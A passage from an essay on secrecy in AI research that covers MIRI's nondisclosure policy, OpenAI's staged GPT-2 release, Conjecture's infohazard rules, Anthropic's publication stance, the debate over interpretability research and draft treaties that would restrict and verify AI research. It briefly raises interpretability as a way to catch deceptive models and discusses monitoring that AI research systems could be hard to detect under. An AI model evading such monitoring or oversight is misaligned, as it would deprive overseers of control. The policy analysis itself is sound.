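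Another contributor pointed out that publication had once changed a major donor's mind. Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier work, but in 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one reviewer was impressed by logical induction. MIRI could still raise money after the policy began, but it had a reputation built partly on published work, which a new institute with the same rule would have lacked.

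The best evidence of MIRI's honesty is that it admitted the failure in 2020. It could have exploited its donors' trust by continuing to report steady progress, since nobody outside could have contradicted it. But donors learned of the failure only after the people doing the work had lost hope in it.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor did research at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) wrote that the institute became very secretive in 2017, when its leaders came to believe that human-level AI might arrive soon, and that many of her colleagues worked on secret projects. MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were doing, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

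She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, saying that open discussion of the question could make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous they were.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She says psychedelic drugs were involved, but also connects the break with her surroundings, where people had encouraged her for more than a year to take seriously the idea that an ordinary blog post might help destroy the world. She asks whether it is surprising that she came to believe she could destroy the world with her own thoughts.

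Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that Taylor had left out the influence of a social circle that was hostile to MIRI and encouraged psychedelic use. He thought this explained most of the breakdowns she described, though he said he didn't have hard evidence for every point. Taylor answered him in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). By then LessWrong readers had given his comment 382 points, while the score of her original post had fallen from over 200 to 61. Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI funded but who didn't know its secrets, thought its leaders had probably acted in good faith.

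These accounts don't settle what caused Taylor's illness, and one person's illness would be weak evidence of how secrecy affects staff in general. Her description of the rules is useful whatever the cause. Soares presented secrecy as a way for colleagues to talk freely among themselves, but Taylor describes rules that stopped them from asking about each other's work. MIRI may have relaxed those rules by the time he announced the policy, the year after she left, or people may have talked freely only within each secret project. Soares doesn't mention such internal restrictions, and outsiders can't tell how common they were.

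Soares and Taylor agree that it is a burden to believe one's own ideas might be catastrophic. Soares thought researchers would worry less if they knew their ideas would stay private. This would help someone afraid of publishing, but not someone afraid of the thoughts themselves. Secrecy might even worsen that second fear by making it harder to ask a sensible outsider whether it is justified.

### Whether there was anything worth hiding

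Some of the evidence that MIRI's secrets weren't very dangerous comes from its own staff. Soares wrote in 2018 that most outsiders would consider the new research of academic interest at best, and that its methods wouldn't be able to recognize cats in photographs anytime soon. The researcher in the discussion of Kwa's experience thought the hazards were probably not severe because the team was stuck. The researcher also suggested that an alignment group could work in public until it began to get impressive results and only then go private, since a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once.

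This suggestion would preserve most of the benefits of open research, but it assumes that people can recognize when an idea becomes dangerous, which McMillan and Abelson failed to do in 1940. Anyone who wanted to continue the work could also still use everything a group published before going private. Soares's rule avoids both problems but hides many harmless ideas.

The case for keeping the old research secret has probably become weaker since 2018. Soares had said that the danger of advancing capabilities would be smaller if powerful AI was close. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence, and the MIRI strategy update reported that recent chatbots had made some of them more pessimistic. Those researchers now thought it more plausible that companies could build a catastrophic system with few or no further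 advances in method. If so, publishing an unfinished alternative to gradient descent would add little to the danger.

MIRI doesn't appear to have published a full account of the research it began in 2017. Writing one would take time, and Soares and Yudkowsky may see little benefit in it, since by 2024 they believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent. Without one, nobody outside the institute can check whether any of the research was dangerous.

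## Secrecy rules at other AI organizations since 2019

MIRI withheld unfinished research, but other AI organizations have withheld things people could have used immediately, such as trained models and faster training methods.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Three months after MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default rule, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2, so it withheld the trained model and released a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

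A trained language model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. OpenAI described the model and its results but withheld the parameters, then released larger and larger versions over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Outside partners helped with the research, but OpenAI made the decisions.

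OpenAI's default was the opposite of MIRI's. It planned to publish the full GPT-2 model unless the smaller versions caused harm. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions already released. This may be because the caution worked or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

Withholding the model didn't stop other people from building it. According to the same item, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full GPT-2. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling did so in August 2019, six months after the announcement. The announcement probably helped them by showing that such a model was possible.

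Larger language models were already available when OpenAI published the complete GPT-2 model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan so that developers of future models would have a test case. It also hoped the release would help people detect text written by GPT-2, which fits Bostrom's point that releasing more information can sometimes reduce a danger.

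*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the original decision. It argued that researchers have to consider how people might misuse a model if AI is to keep progressing sustainably as it becomes more powerful. This argument supports the decision better than any claim about GPT-2 itself. A delay of a few months gives little protection against determined rivals, but it gives a laboratory time to practise a procedure it may need later.

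### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on alignment, wanted to stop ideas from spreading as well as code. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the rules it gave its staff. They cover information that could help someone build more powerful AI sooner, and they exclude anything that would merely embarrass the company. Each project has one of three levels:

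- **Secret:** only individuals on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** staff may discuss the project with particular groups, such as another alignment organization, but may not write about it on public sites.
- **Public:** anyone may know, and staff should assume that they can never take the information back.

Conjecture made its chief executive, Connor Leahy, the coordinator who knows every secret. Anyone may ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal. Projects that could "conceivably" advance capabilities should start as secret, a test almost as broad as Leake's claim that basically all ideas about AI are hazardous.

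Releasing a secret takes much more agreement. Everyone on the project and the coordinator must agree before it becomes private. Everyone must agree again before it becomes public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must also approve. These rules guard against the unilateralist's curse, but they also let any one member block the release of a harmless result.

Conjecture also explained why the lists should be short. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 21 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent.

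Conjecture's staff may tell colleagues only that they are working on something secret, much as Taylor described at MIRI. Anyone asked directly should admit to following a secrecy policy and explain why. Conjecture also told staff not to reveal its interest in methods that other people had already published, because this would draw attention to the methods, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

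Conjecture's policy asks staff to share a secret aloud with someone on the list and to avoid putting it in writing where possible. This resembles a voluntary Interdict of Merlin, with the same risk that knowledge disappears when the people who have it leave. The rule probably exists because people can easily forward a message by mistake, as Conjecture designed the policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks.

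Yudkowsky commented on Conjecture's secrecy policy before the company published it, and the company was considering him as one of its trusted outsiders. This is better evidence that he influenced a secrecy rule than anything connected with the novel. But he was one of several advisers, along with Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, and the acknowledgements don't record what he suggested.

Under the policy Conjecture published in 2022, anyone who intentionally leaks a secret loses their job, including senior leaders. Leahy judges whether a leak was intentional, unless he is the suspect, in which case a colleague decides. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, so the rules may have changed since.

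### Anthropic's rule, and the difference between ideas and abilities

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It does publish research on training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and on checking whether they are. The statement doesn't identify who decides which category a result belongs to or give a procedure for releasing a result later. It was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, but that doesn't show how strictly the company follows it.

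Anthropic also said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once publicly available models had nearly caught up.

Keeping a research idea secret is different from limiting access to a model. Once other researchers understand an idea, nobody can take it back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can choose its users, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw the model. It loses this control if it publishes the parameters, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-2, because anyone can then run a copy. A company can also publish a method while refusing to let outsiders use the model it produced.

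Limiting access becomes much harder when many people have the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, considers existing systems safe enough to keep using. If developers created a catastrophically dangerous one, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips for forbidden uses, such as biological weapons development, or check that those chips ran only approved models. The paper concludes that containment might be prohibitively difficult and that never training such a model would cost far less.

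### The dispute over interpretability research

Anthropic's rule is easiest to apply when a result clearly helps either safety or capabilities. Interpretability research, the study of how AI models compute their answers, may help both. People who understand how a model works might detect deception before it does harm, but they might also see how to make the model more powerful.

Alignment researchers began to argue about publishing interpretability research partly because of H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a new language model design. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a participant in the dispute recalled that some safety researchers feared H3 was a capabilities advance that came from interpretability.

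In the LessWrong comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one person argued that publishing was clearly worthwhile because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so a small boost to interpretability would make a large relative difference. Leake starts from the same imbalance and concludes that researchers should keep quiet. The disagreement is about who can use a typical result. If it is useful mainly to people trying to understand models, openness favours safety, but if it also helps people trying to build stronger ones, the larger group probably gains more.

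Another commenter thought interpretability was safe to publish only because it didn't work very well yet. They imagined understanding AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, well enough to rewrite its method by hand as ordinary code. That kind of understanding would make AI easier both to align and to improve. The commenter compared AI research to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. It might take years to find out which results had helped whom. Soares gave much the same reason for MIRI's rule.

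Those who favoured publishing didn't deny that some results might be dangerous. One of them would hold back a result they strongly suspected of advancing capabilities, but saw no reason for caution about the whole field. Another quoted an argument that interpretability will succeed through software tools that thousands of people use and gradually improve, rather than through one great insight. On this view secrecy would be very harmful. Open tools might bring capabilities forward by six months, but that could be worth it if, five years later, everyone could look inside their models and routinely did so. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne added that academics will publish something in any case, and that it might as well be interpretability research.

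The evidence is inconclusive. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the participant who had mentioned H3 knew of earlier papers that credited interpretability for an improvement, but of none whose improvement had lasted as models grew. They added that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, argues that many fundamental improvements have come from long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another. The essay also counts informal analysis as interpretability, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Understanding a model can evidently help people improve it, but this doesn't show that safety researchers' publications have led to improvements.

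### Treaties that would restrict research

A company that keeps a discovery secret can't stop a rival from making the same discovery. MIRI's governance team has proposed that governments restrict such research everywhere, as have Yudkowsky and Soares in material accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement written for the MIRI team. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the number of arithmetic operations a developer could use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese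 model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit.

The drafters think limits on computing would fail without limits on research, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". Better algorithms have historically cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without approval. A single discovery can have the same effect much faster. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

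*Article VIII* of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research on better methods for creating the most advanced models, training methods suited to ordinary computers, alternatives to machine learning, and improvements in AI chips. An international body would decide which research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the governance team's version makes exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

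| | Interdict of Merlin | Draft treaties |
|---|---|---|
| What is blocked | Learning dangerous spells from writing | Doing, teaching or publishing banned research |
| Teaching in person | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Making the discovery again | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Who enforces it | Nobody needs to | National agencies, international inspectors and other states |
| Whether it can change | No known way | Amendments, and a review every three years in MIRI's version |

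The Interdict and the treaties are both meant to bind everyone, but the treaties forbid much more. A professor under the treaty couldn't discuss a banned training method with a student or try to find one alone. The treaty's main purpose is to prevent the knowledge from existing, so secrecy would matter mostly when prevention had failed. *Article IX* would have each country set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. McGonagall took a similar precaution when she stopped Harry from describing partial Transfiguration until they had moved somewhere safe.

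Unlike the Interdict, a treaty depends on governments catching those who disobey. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to do this, including whistleblowers, search warrants and AI programs that review researchers' code. It cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The draft agreement would move only groups of more than sixteen such chips into monitored facilities, so experiments on eight or fewer, which Scher calls "effectively undetectable", would escape monitoring.

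Enforcement is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need enough chips to risk attracting attention. Scher also thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced research, and that most would stop if it became a crime. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. At 10 per cent, if progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold saving in computing that now takes about four years to achieve would take about forty. Both assumptions are crude, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research before long. AI systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than people, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections.

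The precedents are not very encouraging. *Restricting dangerous research*, a LessWrong survey of earlier attempts, describes how the American government treated cryptography as a munition from 1954. Researchers published strong methods anyway, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. According to the survey, nuclear secrecy worked better because a few designs and measurements saved years of work, censors could recognize them, and anyone building a bomb needed large, visible facilities. AI research shares these features much less. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept tens of thousands of people working on them for two decades. That treaty had no inspection system, and the proposals for AI try to provide one.

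Some governments may have to choose between tolerating a violation and using force. Merlin's ban never required attacks on laboratories, but MIRI's draft would allow targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if sanctions and other pressure failed.

Critics also fear that governments would abuse powers to track chips, interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people permanent power. This reply is strong only if superintelligence is likely soon. It also doesn't explain why officials would use their new powers honestly, though narrow legal authority and inspectors from several countries would help. In MIRI's version, the United States and China would each have a veto over the main decisions, so people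 elsewhere would be bound by rules they had little say in.

The drafters know that governments aren't ready to sign. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the introduction to the book's treaty, presents the text as an illustration and says that its drafters are not policymakers. Some AI companies' leaders have taken a more modest position, asking for the means to slow development without endorsing a ban on research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced their statement, which asks the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of Google and OpenAI.

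### Commercial secrecy and public oversight

A company that refuses to publish its best methods may be protecting the public, but it is also protecting its business. Anthropic sells Claude in competition with other companies, so it would have reason to hide capabilities research even if its managers had no interest in safety. Outsiders can learn most about a company's motives from decisions that hurt its business. Anthropic has published alignment methods that it calls economically valuable, and in 2022 it held Claude back when it could have released the model earlier. These choices suggest that commerce wasn't its only motive, but they don't show that each unpublished result is dangerous, which outsiders can't check.

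Secrecy can also hide misconduct. Conjecture's rules apply to hazardous information about capabilities, but once a project is secret, staff must treat everything related to it as secret unless the group has agreed otherwise. An employee who saw something improper would have to take any doubts to the project leader or to Leahy.

Defenders of secrecy can answer that inspectors may see what the public can't. Scher points out that American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and suggests similar auditors for AI companies. An automated reviewer could report that a company had broken a rule without revealing the company's methods. He also proposes protected channels and financial rewards for whistleblowers. One American programme pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 per cent of the money regulators recover.

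Outside evaluators can also check a company. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic promised to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. An evaluator can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon without learning how the company trained it, so a company can keep its ideas secret and still have its models' abilities tested. This is the best reply to the charge that secrecy prevents oversight, but a voluntary promise lets the company choose the evaluator and the terms. Governments could instead require access by law.

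Even official evaluators might tell the public very little. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the international body could test new models and share summaries, but the details would stay secret unless its director thought releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction. This is close to the default MIRI adopted for its own research in 2018, although the director would answer to governments. The public would have no more evidence than MIRI's donors had for judging whether the secrecy was justified.
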